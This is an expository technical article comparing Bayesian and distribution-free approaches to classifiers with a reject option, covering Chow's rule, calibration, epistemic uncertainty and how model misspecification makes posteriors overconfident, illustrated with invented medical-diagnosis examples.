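# Abstaining classifiers when the model is wrong: Bayesian methods and distribution-free guarantees compared

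## Abstaining classifiers and what it means for a model to be wrong

An abstaining classifier, or classifier with a reject option, can output "no prediction" instead of a label. People use such classifiers where a wrong label has serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis or fraud assessment, and hand the declined cases to an expert, a further test or a slower procedure. Abstaining helps only if the classifier declines cases it would probably have gotten wrong. Many methods use a statistical model to look for these cases. They compute the probability, under the model, that the best label is wrong, and abstain when it is too high. In general, this probability is reliable only if the model allows for the process that generated the data. Conformal prediction and several other approaches don't require this, but they make other assumptions about the data.

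Balsubramani (2016), in *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction*, illustrates the choice with a general practitioner who sees a patient with ambiguous symptoms. The doctor can commit to a diagnosis, which may be disastrously wrong, or refer the patient to a specialist, which is safer but costs time and money. Suppose the doctor has to tell bacterial from viral infections, a wrong diagnosis costs 1 and a referral costs 0.2. Six invented patients:

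| Patient | Doctor's action | True infection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | diagnoses bacterial | bacterial | 0 |
| 2 | diagnoses viral | viral | 0 |
| 3 | refers | bacterial | 0.2 |
| 4 | diagnoses viral | bacterial | 1 |
| 5 | diagnoses bacterial | bacterial | 0 |
| 6 | refers | viral | 0.2 |

The acceptance rate is the share of inputs on which the classifier predicts, here 4 out of 6, or 67%. The selective risk is the error rate among accepted inputs, here 1 out of 4, or 25%. The rejection cost, written c, is the fixed loss for abstaining. With two labels, c lies between 0 and 1/2, because tossing a coin has an expected loss of 1/2 and abstaining should not be worse than that. The doctor's average loss is 1.4/6, or about 0.23 per patient. Tossing a coin for the two referred patients would have raised it to an expected 0.33.

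Papers differ in their terms and in how they calculate error rates. Many call the acceptance rate "coverage", but in conformal prediction "coverage" means the probability that a set of candidate labels contains the true one. When Balsubramani bounds the abstention rate, the formal error rate is the number of errors divided by the total number of patients, including those on whom the classifier abstains. Here that gives 17% instead of 25%.

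### Chow's rule

The best policy for a known label distribution goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, studied machines that read printed characters blurred by worn type and electrical noise. A later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the optimum rejection rule together with a general relation between error and rejection probabilities. Write p(y|x) for the probability of label y given input x, and p_max(x) for the largest of these probabilities. The derivation takes two lines:

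$$\text{expected loss at } x:\quad 1-p_{\max}(x)\ \text{ if the classifier predicts},\qquad c\ \text{ if it abstains}$$

$$\text{so predict the most probable label if } 1-p_{\max}(x)\le c,\ \text{and abstain otherwise.}$$

The overall expected loss is the average of these losses over inputs, so choosing the smaller one at every x minimizes it.

For c = 0.2, the classifier predicts only if the top label has probability at least 0.8. If a patient has a 90% chance of a bacterial infection, the expected loss is 0.1 if the doctor diagnoses it and 0.2 if the doctor refers the patient, so the doctor should diagnose. At 70%, the expected loss from diagnosing is 0.3, so the doctor should refer. At 80%, the two losses are equal. One can therefore read c as the largest probability of error that the user will tolerate on a single case, as Balsubramani does.

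This reasoning assumes that p(y|x) is the true probability. If a model puts it at 0.9 and the truth is 0.7, the doctor diagnoses with an expected loss of 0.3, when a referral would have had a loss of 0.2. An error that does not cross the threshold (0.95 for a true 0.85, say) does not affect this decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports gains over the single threshold on remote-sensing images.

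### Fixed cost, bounded risk, bounded abstention

A hospital may not know how bad a referral is relative to a misdiagnosis, but it may know that it can tolerate errors in up to 12% of the diagnoses it issues, or that its specialists can see up to half of the patients. These limits give two more versions of the problem. One is to maximise the acceptance rate under a cap on selective risk, and the other is to minimise selective risk under a cap on abstention.

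Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that all three versions have the same kind of solution. The classifier chooses the label with the smallest expected loss. That loss is the conditional risk r(x), which equals 1 − p_max(x) when every error has a loss of 1. The classifier accepts every input whose conditional risk is below a threshold and rejects every input above it. Inputs exactly at the threshold may need to be accepted at random with some probability, which matters only when many inputs share the same risk.

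A swapping argument makes the result plausible. If a policy refused a patient with risk 0.1 and accepted one with risk 0.3, exchanging the two would leave the acceptance rate as it was and lower the selective risk. So a good policy accepts patients in order of risk, and the versions of the problem differ only in where it stops. Take four equally large groups of patients with conditional risks of 2%, 10%, 24% and 45%:

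| Formulation | Requirement | Groups that get a diagnosis | Acceptance rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | c = 0.2 | 2%, 10% | 50% | 6% |
| Bounded selective risk | at most 12% | 2%, 10%, 24% | 75% | 12% |
| Bounded selective risk | at most 15% | 2%, 10%, 24%, and a random 30% of the 45% group | 82.5% | 15% |
| Bounded abstention | accept at least 50% | 2%, 10% | 50% | 6% |

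Under the 12% cap, patients with a 24% risk of misdiagnosis still get a diagnosis because the safer groups lower the average. A cap on selective risk is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it holds on average over the accepted inputs. A conditional guarantee would have to hold for each input or each group, and the 12% cap does not hold for the group at 24%.

Franc and colleagues credit the two cost-free versions to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek, but in 1957 Chow had already considered minimising the error rate at a given rejection rate. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with finding the optimum under a technical condition, and removes that condition by randomising.

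The three versions differ, however, in what they require of a model. With a fixed cost, the threshold is c itself, so the predicted probabilities must be accurate. With a cap on risk or abstention, the threshold depends on the whole distribution and people usually tune it on labelled data, after which only the ordering of the inputs matters. Franc and colleagues call any score that preserves this ordering a proper uncertainty score. Suppose an overconfident model halves every risk in the table. At c = 0.2 it wrongly accepts the 24% group, which it now puts at 12%, but the order is intact, so tuning the threshold corrects the error. No threshold can correct a model that ranks the 45% group as the safest.

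### Two meanings of "Bayes"

The Bayes-optimal rule, or Bayes predictor, minimises expected loss under the true distribution. It involves no prior and no learning, and is the best that anyone who knew p(y|x) could do. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, stress that it belongs to no particular learning procedure. Chow's rule is Bayes-optimal in this sense.

Bayesian inference is a way of learning. It starts from a model class, meaning a set of distributions p(y|x, θ) that the analyst treats as possible, puts a prior distribution on the parameter θ, and updates the prior to a posterior p(θ|D) when data D arrive. Averaging over the posterior gives the posterior predictive probability of a label:

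$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

Replacing p(y|x) in Chow's rule with this number gives posterior-based rejection. Franc and Paplham show that this method minimises the loss averaged over parameters, training data and new cases, all drawn from the analyst's own prior and model.

The two can disagree even when the model is right. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain symptom have a bacterial infection, and the doctor has seen four of them, all bacterial (this happens 24% of the time). A uniform prior on the unknown rate works like one imaginary earlier patient of each kind, so the posterior predictive probability is 5/6, or 0.83, and at c = 0.2 the doctor diagnoses. A prior equivalent to two imaginary patients of each kind gives 6/8, or 0.75, and the doctor refers. The Bayes-optimal rule, which uses the true 0.7, also refers. After 400 patients with 280 bacterial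 infections, the two priors give 0.699 and 0.698, so the doctor refers with either prior, in agreement with the Bayes-optimal rule.

The example also separates two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the labels. Here, 30% of patients with the symptom have a viral infection, however much the doctor learns about the rate. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true distribution, and more data can reduce it. One measure of it is regret, the extra expected loss compared with the Bayes-optimal predictor. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, confirm that the right score to threshold in ordinary selective prediction is the total risk, which is the aleatoric part plus regret. If the user also caps selective regret, the best score is a weighted sum that can give regret more weight than the aleatoric part. For the symptom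 above, diagnosing "bacterial" has zero regret because knowing the true rate would not change the label, but the total risk is 0.3, so Chow's rule refers the patient.

### Calibration and exchangeability

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is calibrated on average, 80% of the patients to whom it assigns an 80% chance of bacterial infection have one. If the predicted probability of the top label is calibrated in this way at every level, the selective risk of Chow's rule cannot exceed c. At c = 0.2, for example, the top label of every accepted patient has a predicted probability of at least 0.8, so at most 20% of the accepted labels are wrong.

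A predictor can be calibrated without distinguishing between cases. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that a predictor that always outputs the average label is perfectly calibrated. If 60% of all patients have bacterial infections, such a predictor gives every patient a probability of 0.6 and, at c = 0.2, refers them all.

A classifier can also be calibrated on average but not within a particular group. Suppose it gives 1,000 patients a 0.8 probability of bacterial infection, and 800 of them have one. If 100 of these patients have kidney disease and only 50 of those have a bacterial infection, the classifier is calibrated on average at this level, but predicting infection is wrong for half the kidney patients. Group-wise calibration requires stated probabilities to match outcome rates within each group, and multicalibration requires this across a rich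 collection of overlapping groups. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures multicalibration error as the largest average gap between outcome and stated probability over a chosen class of weightings, each of which selects part of the population.

Distribution-free guarantees, which are bounds that hold for every data distribution, usually assume that examples are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) notes that independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable examples need not be independent. For example, if one of two differently biased coins is picked at random and tossed ten times, the tosses are exchangeable but not independent. Patients who arrive before an epidemic are not exchangeable with those who arrive during it. Exchangeability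 is useful because it determines the probability of each rank. Among twenty exchangeable measurements without ties, the newest is the largest with probability exactly 1/20, whatever the distribution.

### Four ways to be wrong

Under the usual definition, given by Jewson (2026) in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a model class is correctly specified if some parameter value θ* in it reproduces the distribution that generated the data, and misspecified if none does. Under regularity conditions, a misspecified posterior still converges as data accumulate, but to the pseudo-true model, which is the member of the class closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence (the average log-ratio of true to model probability). *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) uses a broader definition that counts the prior as part of the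 model. For abstention it helps to treat the prior separately, because a poor prior does a different kind of damage.

A doctor might rely on one blood marker and model the chance of bacterial infection as a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the marker level increases.

A prior can be wrong even when the model class is correct. The curve then has the right form, but the prior favours the wrong location for it. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) shows that Bayesian statements about parameters have a long-run guarantee when the analyst's prior is also the distribution that produced the parameters, and that the guarantee can fail otherwise. A wrong prior therefore threatens the average-case guarantee in small samples. Jewson notes that the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate, whereas more data generally do not cure a wrong model. The exception is a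 prior that gives the truth no weight, which amounts to leaving the truth out of the class.

*A wrong noise model.* Suppose that at every marker level one patient in ten has the opposite infection to the one that the curve would have produced. Where the curve reads s, the true probability is 0.1 + 0.8s. The boundary at one half stays put, so a classifier that never abstains loses nothing. The abstaining one does: a stated 0.85 is really 0.78, which at c = 0.2 calls for a referral. At c = 0.05 the doctor should refer everybody, because no true probability exceeds 0.9, yet the curve clears patients for diagnosis wherever it reads 0.95 or more. A wrong noise model thus threatens calibration, and with it any selective risk computed from the model's own probabilities. (Fitting the curve to such data would flatten it somewhat, moving the errors around without removing them.)

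A model can be wrong because its class omits the true boundary. If bacterial infections occur at both very low and very high marker levels, no rising curve can fit, and the doctor may confidently misdiagnose patients at one end of the range. *DEUP* (2021) defines misspecification this way, as the Bayes predictor lying outside the set of functions that the learner considers. Misspecification threatens Bayesian large-sample guarantees, as well as guarantees for methods that assume a realisable problem, where some classifier in the class labels every example correctly. Measures of model uncertainty may not detect it. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) observes that the members of an ensemble usually come from one class, so the spread of their predictions does not include their shared error. *Position* (2025) adds that bias in the estimated mean appears as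 extra label noise. It also argues that this kind of misspecification vanishes for sufficiently flexible neural networks, though Jewson cautions that misspecification remains possible even in some very complex models.

*Test data from another distribution.* The curve may be right for the hospital that supplied the data but wrong for a children's clinic. Even if every patient's conditional risk stays the same, the mix of patients can change. Accepting the first three of the four groups in the table gives a selective risk of 12%. If the four groups' shares change from 25% each to 10%, 10%, 60% and 20%, the selective risk rises to 19.5%. Such changes threaten distribution-free guarantees in particular. For conformal methods, *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the main assumption behind these guarantees as exchangeability of the calibration and test points.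 New data may also contain inputs unlike any in the training set. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the label is uncertain, from novelty rejection, where the training data were sparse or absent. A threshold on the fitted curve handles only ambiguity, because the curve gives its most extreme probabilities at the ends of the marker's range, including levels that no training patient had.

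## Why practical abstention methods are so often Bayesian

Balsubramani wrote in 2016 that the practically useful approaches to abstaining are "most often Bayesian" and that the literature does not analyse them under misspecification. If so, most abstaining classifiers in use depend on a model that may be wrong, and nobody has analysed what happens when it is. The claim is a single sentence in a survey of related work, with two citations and no count of methods, and whether it is true depends a good deal on how "Bayesian" is defined.

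### Checking the remark

One of the two citations is a 1997 paper by Hansen, Liisberg and Salamon on the trade-off between errors and rejections. The other is *The interaction between classification and rejection performance for distance-based reject-option classifiers* (2006), by Landgrebe, Tax and colleagues. It deals with problems where the training data describe one class well and the other poorly. In machine fault diagnosis, for example, an engineer can easily collect data from a healthy machine, but producing every possible fault would be too expensive.

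Landgrebe (2007), in *Operating Characteristics for the Design and Optimisation of Classification Systems*, reprints the paper and gives the rule. The classifier labels an input x as belonging to the well-known "target" class only if

$$p(x\mid \text{target})>t\quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{target})\,p(x\mid\text{target})-P(\text{outlier})\,p(x\mid\text{outlier})>s.$$

The condition with s applies Bayes' theorem, and at s = 0 it selects the class that is more probable given x. The condition with t rejects inputs unlike anything in the target class. The "priors" P(target) and P(outlier) are the shares of the two classes in the population. In the experiments, the engineer fits a density to each class and treats it as the true one, without placing a prior on its parameters or averaging over them. So the method is Bayesian only in that it turns fitted class densities into class probabilities. Landgrebe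 describes the central difficulty, a class missing from the training data, as "lacking a closed Bayesian formalism".

A model that omits a class is also wrong, and the paper analyses this case. Landgrebe and colleagues trained three classifiers on two classes, then tested them on data that also contained a third, spread evenly over the feature space. Without the density threshold t, the average of the three classes' error rates was 35% for a linear classifier, 42% for a quadratic one and 40% for a mixture of Gaussians. With the threshold, the averages fell to 20%, 12% and 9% respectively. This was a simulation with an invented third class, and it gives no bound for any other. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, by Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, also examines Chow's rule with inaccurate probabilities. Given both papers, "not analysed" seems too strong, and "without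 guarantees" would be more accurate.

The first half of the remark is harder to defend, because in the experiments section of the same paper Balsubramani writes that a large majority of empirical work on abstention adapts a linear classifier such as a support vector machine. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes and scores each input by its distance from that boundary. To make it abstain, researchers reject every input whose distance, or margin, is below a threshold, which they can choose to minimise the abstaining loss on data. The margin is not a probability, and the method has no prior or posterior.

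The two statements are compatible if "Bayesian" just means "aimed at the Bayes-optimal rule". Theorists judge the support vector methods by how close they come to that rule. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) reviews this work. Much of it replaces the abstaining loss, which is hard to minimise directly, with a convex "double hinge" loss. Grandvalet and colleagues designed a variant to estimate conditional probabilities only near the points where the optimal decision changes.

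The vocabulary of pattern recognition adds to the confusion, because "posterior probability" there usually means p(y|x), the probability of a class given the input, which need not involve any uncertainty about parameters. *Learning to predict with a guaranteed error* uses the term this way when it describes the optimal strategy as a threshold on the conditional risk. Cordelia, Foggia and colleagues use "Bayesian" in *Optimizing the Error/Reject Trade-off for a Multi-expert System* to refer to the rule that combines the outputs of several classifiers. Dalitz, reviewing rejection rules for nearest-neighbour classifiers, places Chow within Bayesian decision theory but notes that Chow assumed all classes and probabilities were known in advance.

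*OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992), an early large comparison, analysed results from a conference where more than 25 organisations had run their systems on 58,646 handwritten digits. Most submissions gave a confidence between 0 and 1 for each digit, but the scoring used only the order of these numbers, so they did not have to be probabilities. The systems' algorithms differed widely, yet 34 of 38 systems traded errors for rejections in much the same way. Geist and Wilkinson nevertheless proposed a probabilistic ideal. Their ideal system would classify every unambiguous digit correctly with confidence 1. For an ambiguous digit, it would choose the most probable reading, and its confidence would equal the probability that this reading was right, which is the probability Chow's rule uses.

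Practical abstention methods are often Bayesian in the loose sense that they usually try to approximate Chow's rule using an estimate of p(y|x). The evidence doesn't support the claim that they often use posterior inference.

### The argument for using a posterior

There is still a good argument for full Bayesian inference, and it explains why people treat it as the standard that looser methods approximate. It has four steps:

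1. Chow's rule needs the probability of each label given the input.
2. Nobody knows this probability, but a prior, a model and a finite data set yield a posterior predictive probability.
3. If the parameters really come from the prior and the data from the model, thresholding this probability minimises the expected loss.
4. Under the same condition, the error rates computed from it are correct on average.

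A classifier that outputs probabilities also needs only one extra line of code to abstain, and a hospital that changes its referral cost c only has to change the threshold. A classifier trained with the double hinge loss would have to be retrained, because that loss depends on c.

The third step has a short proof, which follows the one that Franc and Paplham give for a related rule. Let H(x, D) be the label that a rule would choose for input x after training data D, and let S(x, D) be 1 if the rule predicts and 0 if it abstains. Then

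$$\text{expected loss}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,D)}\Big[S(x,D)\,P\big(y\neq H(x,D)\mid x,D\big)+\big(1-S(x,D)\big)\,c\Big].$$

The derivation of Chow's rule applies to each pair (x, D) with p(y|x, D) in place of p(y|x), so the best choice is to predict the most probable label if 1 − max p(y|x, D) is at most c, and to abstain otherwise.

The assumption enters through P(y ≠ H | x, D), a probability under whatever process produced the parameters, the training data and the new case. It equals one minus the posterior predictive probability only if that process was the analyst's prior followed by the analyst's model. (The usual formula also requires that the inputs alone carry no information about the parameters.)

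The fourth step uses the same quantity. Averaging it over the accepted cases gives

$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{accepted})=\mathbb{E}\big[\,1-\max_y p(y\mid x,D)\;\big|\;\text{accepted}\big]\le c.$$

Suppose that a hospital sees many symptoms, that the share of bacterial infections is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across symptoms, and that the doctor has seen four earlier patients with each. A uniform prior is then exactly right. At c = 0.2 the doctor diagnoses only when all four earlier patients had the same kind of infection, because three out of four gives a predictive probability of only 4/6. This happens for 40% of symptoms. Averaged over the diagnoses for these symptoms, the predicted and actual error rates are both 1/6, or 17%.

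The doctor's error rate varies by symptom. If a symptom's true bacterial rate is 95%, only 5% of the diagnoses the doctor issues are wrong. At 70%, 31% are wrong, and at 50%, half are. The doctor's 17% is therefore only a marginal guarantee, which averages over symptoms. It also depends on the prior, since a hospital that mostly saw symptoms with true rates of 50–70% would have far more errors.

### The well-calibrated Bayesian

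A. P. Dawid proved a long-run version of this argument in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster states a probability for an event each day, learns the outcome, and updates by Bayes' rule before the next forecast. If any rule selects infinitely many of these days using only what the forecaster knew before each outcome, then under the forecaster's own probability distribution, the difference between the average forecast and the observed frequency on the selected days converges to zero with probability one.

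The theorem holds because, given the past, the difference between outcome and forecast has an expected value of zero, so the differences average out. It applies to abstention because "accept when the top label has a probability of at least 0.8" is a permitted way to select days. A Bayesian doctor who keeps learning outcomes must therefore be certain that accepted diagnoses will, in the long run, be wrong exactly as often as predicted.

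The doctor's certainty may not be justified, however. Suppose the doctor treats patients as independent draws with one unknown bacterial rate, but the infections actually alternate between bacterial and viral. The forecasts settle near 0.5. They look calibrated over all days, but on days that follow a bacterial case, the true frequency of bacterial infection is zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the doctor's model gives the alternating sequence a probability of zero. At c = 0.2 the doctor refers nearly everyone, though someone who noticed the pattern could diagnose every patient correctly.

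The long-run result depends just as much on feedback. Many classifiers stop learning once they are in use, and then their only remaining guarantee is an average over the prior, even if the model is right. A doctor who has seen four bacterial cases out of four and never learns another outcome will go on predicting 83%, whatever the true rate.

### Total uncertainty and regret

A single posterior predictive probability can hide how much evidence the doctor has. With a uniform prior, a symptom with 9 bacterial cases in 10 gets a probability of (9 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.833, and so does a symptom with 4 in 4. Chow's rule must therefore make the same decision for both symptoms, although the doctor has less evidence about the second.

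Franc and Paplham separate the two. For ordinary 0/1 loss, where every error costs 1, they define the total uncertainty T and the conditional regret E as

$$T(x,D)=1-\max_y p(y\mid x,D),$$

$$E(x,D)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\Big[\max_y p(y\mid x,\theta)\Big]-\max_y p(y\mid x,D).$$

T is the predicted probability of an error. E is the part the doctor could expect to avoid by learning the true parameters. The remainder, T − E, is the expected error rate of someone who already knew them, so it estimates the aleatoric uncertainty.

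The Bayesian reject-option predictor abstains if T is greater than c, which is the posterior-based rejection in the proof above. The epistemic reject-option predictor abstains if E is greater than a second constant, δ. Franc and Paplham prove that it minimises an expected loss in which a prediction incurs its excess loss over the Bayes-optimal prediction, and an abstention incurs a loss of δ. The proof is almost the same as the one above. The loss of the Bayes-optimal prediction doesn't depend on which label the classifier picks, so the best label is unchanged, and at each pair (x, D) the comparison is between E and δ instead of T and c.

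For two labels the regret is easy to calculate. Let θ be the true bacterial rate. If the doctor predicts "bacterial", knowing θ would change the label only if θ were below one half, and the change would then save 1 − 2θ. So

$$E=\int_0^{1/2}(1-2\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

After 4 cases out of 4, the posterior density is 5θ⁴ and the integral is 1/192, or about 0.0052. After 9 out of 10, the density is 110θ⁹(1 − θ) and the integral is about 0.0006. The table adds two more symptoms and compares the decisions at c = 0.2 and δ = 0.002.

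| Earlier bacterial cases | Predictive probability | Total uncertainty T | Regret E | Chow's rule on T | Epistemic rule on E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.0006 | diagnose | diagnose |
| 4 of 4 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.0052 | diagnose | refer |
| 240 of 400 | 0.600 | 0.400 | below 0.000001 | refer | diagnose |
| no earlier patients | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.2500 | refer | refer |

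The regret after four cases is about nine times the regret after ten, mostly because the posterior probability that the symptom is mainly viral is 3.1% after four cases and 0.6% after ten. Both regrets are tiny because a doctor can be very unsure of the rate and still be nearly sure of the best label.

Data from more patients with the 240-in-400 symptom would not improve the diagnosis, and about 40% of the diagnoses would still be wrong. So total uncertainty remains the score to threshold when the aim is to avoid errors, while regret is more useful for deciding where to collect more data.

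The definition also ignores the value of knowing when to refer, because it compares the doctor with a perfectly informed colleague who must always choose a label. If the colleague could also refer patients, at c = 0.2, knowing that the true rate was 70% would change the right decision from diagnosis to referral. The doctor's regret for diagnosing would then be 0.029 after 9 in 10 and 0.044 after 4 in 4. These values are in the same order as under the original definition, but they are much larger and the ratio between them is much smaller.

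Franc and Paplham tested the epistemic rule on simulated regression problems, drawing cubic curves from a Gaussian prior and adding noise of known size. Over 3,000 trials, ranking inputs by epistemic uncertainty gave the lowest regret at every training set size. With little data, ranking by total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the total came from uncertainty about the curve. With more data, noise made up most of the total, and the ranking approached the one produced by a method that ignores epistemic uncertainty. These results confirm the theory in a setting built to satisfy its assumptions, where the exact posterior is easy to calculate.

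### Softmax, dropout and ensembles

The exact posterior for a neural network can't be computed in practice, because that would require integrating over all the network's weights. The common methods approximate different parts of the Bayesian scheme.

The simplest method uses the network's softmax output, which turns its scores for the labels into positive numbers that sum to one, and abstains if the largest is too low. Training such a network with the usual cross-entropy loss amounts to maximum likelihood, the search for the single set of weights θ̂ that makes the training labels most probable. The rule therefore abstains when the estimated risk of error, 1 − max p(y|x, θ̂), is too high. Franc and Paplham class this as a plug-in version of Chow's rule and treat it under non-Bayesian learning. It has no term for epistemic uncertainty. That may not matter with enough data and a correct model,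 but if all 4 cases seen so far were bacterial, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the bacterial rate is 100%. The estimated risk is then zero, and the doctor makes a diagnosis regardless of the referral cost. Engineers usually restrain the weights during training, which makes such extreme estimates less likely, but the output still comes from one setting of the weights.

A Bayesian neural network puts a prior, typically Gaussian, on the weights and approximately averages its predictions over the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, does this with relatively little computation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on after training, run the same input through the network many times and average the outputs. They derive the procedure as an approximation to Bayesian inference, so it is more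 justifiably called Bayesian than a softmax threshold. But the approximation is crude, because the engineer normally chooses the dropout rate and the random variation it causes need not shrink as data accumulate, whereas a posterior under a correct model becomes narrower.

Deep ensembles are even more loosely Bayesian. They average the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points. The average resembles the posterior predictive integral, except that every network has equal weight and nobody has to specify a prior. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, proposed combining similar networks to reduce the error that remained after tuning by cross-validation. When Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017, they presented them as an alternative to Bayesian networks. Franc and Paplham nevertheless list ensembles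 beside dropout as approximations to the Bayesian predictive distribution, and one can use them that way for abstention.

Suppose three networks put the probability of a bacterial infection at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The average is 0.7, so the total uncertainty is 0.3. The networks' estimates of their individual error risks are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.17. The remaining 0.13 is the estimated regret. At c = 0.2 the ensemble abstains, while either of the first two networks alone would have predicted. If all three had given 0.9, the estimated regret would have been zero and the ensemble would have predicted, even if all three had learned the same mistake.

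## How a wrong model class makes a posterior overconfident

The networks in an ensemble can all be wrong in the same way, and so can all the parameter values in an exact posterior. If the model class doesn't include the true model, more data concentrate the posterior on one particular wrong model.

Suppose a hospital has a fixed classifier that labels infections as bacterial or viral, and wants to know when to trust the label and when to refer the patient. Region A contains the 80% of patients who have not taken antibiotics, and the classifier mislabels 2% of them. Region B contains the 20% who have, and the classifier mislabels 42% of them. The hospital's statistician records whether each label was right, and models the errors as independent, with the same probability θ for every patient and a uniform prior on θ.

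In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford describe this model as a common way to turn classifiers, which only output labels, into the probability distributions that Bayes' rule needs. The model assumes that the best classifier has the same error rate at every input.

### Why the posterior settles on one model

To see where the posterior goes, compare two values of the parameter, θ₁ and θ₂. After n patients,

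$$\log\frac{p(\theta_1\mid D)}{p(\theta_2\mid D)}=\log\frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta_1)}{p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta_2)}.$$

The prior term stays fixed while the sum gains a term with every patient. By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches its expected value under the true distribution P₀. Adding and subtracting the log of the true probability inside the expectation gives

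$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x,\theta_1)}{p(y\mid x,\theta_2)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_{\theta_2})-\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_{\theta_1}).$$

If θ₁ is closer to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence than the other value, its log-odds grow in proportion to n and its odds grow exponentially, even if neither value is correct.

In the hospital, 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 42% = 10% of all labels are wrong. The expected log-likelihood per patient is 0.1 log θ + 0.9 log(1 − θ), which is largest at θ = 10%, the pseudo-true value. It is only about 0.002 higher there than at θ = 12%. If exactly 10% of the observed labels are wrong, the data multiply the odds of 10% against 12% by 1.2 after 100 patients, by 7 after 1,000 and by about 450 million after 10,000. After 10,000 patients, the posterior standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points.

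The pseudo-true model still has a divergence of 0.11 per patient from the truth. Every other value of θ has that 0.11 plus an extra amount. The posterior only ranks members of the class against each other, so the shared 0.11 cancels.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, reach the same limit by another route. The posterior is the distribution Q over parameters that minimises

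$$-\int \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p_\theta(x_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{prior})}{n}.$$

The second term keeps Q spread out, but it shrinks to zero as n grows, so Q can collapse onto the best-fitting value. McLatchie and colleagues think this collapse conflicts with how scientists understand uncertainty. The standard model of cosmology predicts an expansion rate for the universe that measurements contradict, and more measurements of the same kind would not make cosmologists surer of any version of that model.

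### The theorems and their conditions

Comparing two values is not a full proof, because in a large class some bad model may fit the data by luck. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, gave conditions that rule this out. The observations are independent draws from P₀, and some member P* of the class has the smallest divergence from P₀, which must be finite. There are two main conditions:

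- The prior gives enough probability to models that are nearly as close to P₀ as P* is. For a target distance εₙ that shrinks with n, this probability must be at least exp(−Lnεₙ²) for some constant L.
- The class is not too complex. Roughly, at most exp(nεₙ²) groups of models must be enough to cover the alternatives to P*, with each group distinguishable from P* by a statistical test.

With a further technical condition on likelihood ratios, the posterior probability of all models farther than a constant times εₙ from P* then goes to zero. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, stress that such conditions are substantially stronger than those for a correct model, and give regression problems where the posterior fails to concentrate near P*. The one-coin model is simple enough to avoid this problem. Variational Bayes approximates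 the posterior with a simpler distribution. Wang and Blei prove in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that this approximation eventually centres on the same pseudo-true value as the exact posterior.

A second theorem describes the posterior's shape. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, show that in large samples the posterior is approximately normal, centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate. Its covariance differs in general from the covariance that the estimate itself has over repeated samples:

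$$\text{posterior: } \tfrac1n V^{-1},\qquad \text{estimate: } \tfrac1n V^{-1}JV^{-1}.$$

V is the curvature of the divergence at the pseudo-true value, and J is the covariance of the score, the derivative of one observation's log-likelihood. Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. If the model is correct, J equals V and the two expressions agree.

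For independent observations, the theorem requires a log-likelihood that is smooth near a unique pseudo-true value, a prior density that is continuous and positive there, an invertible J, and a positive-definite V. It also requires tests that can separate the pseudo-true value from distant parameter values. Such tests exist if the parameter space is compact and the model varies continuously enough with the parameter.

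A Bayesian credible set, which has a stated posterior probability such as 95%, can therefore be too narrow or too wide. Kleijn and van der Vaart use the example of a normal model with an unknown mean and an assumed standard deviation of 1. The 95% credible interval contains the true mean in only 49% of samples if the real standard deviation is 3, and in almost all samples if it is 0.5.

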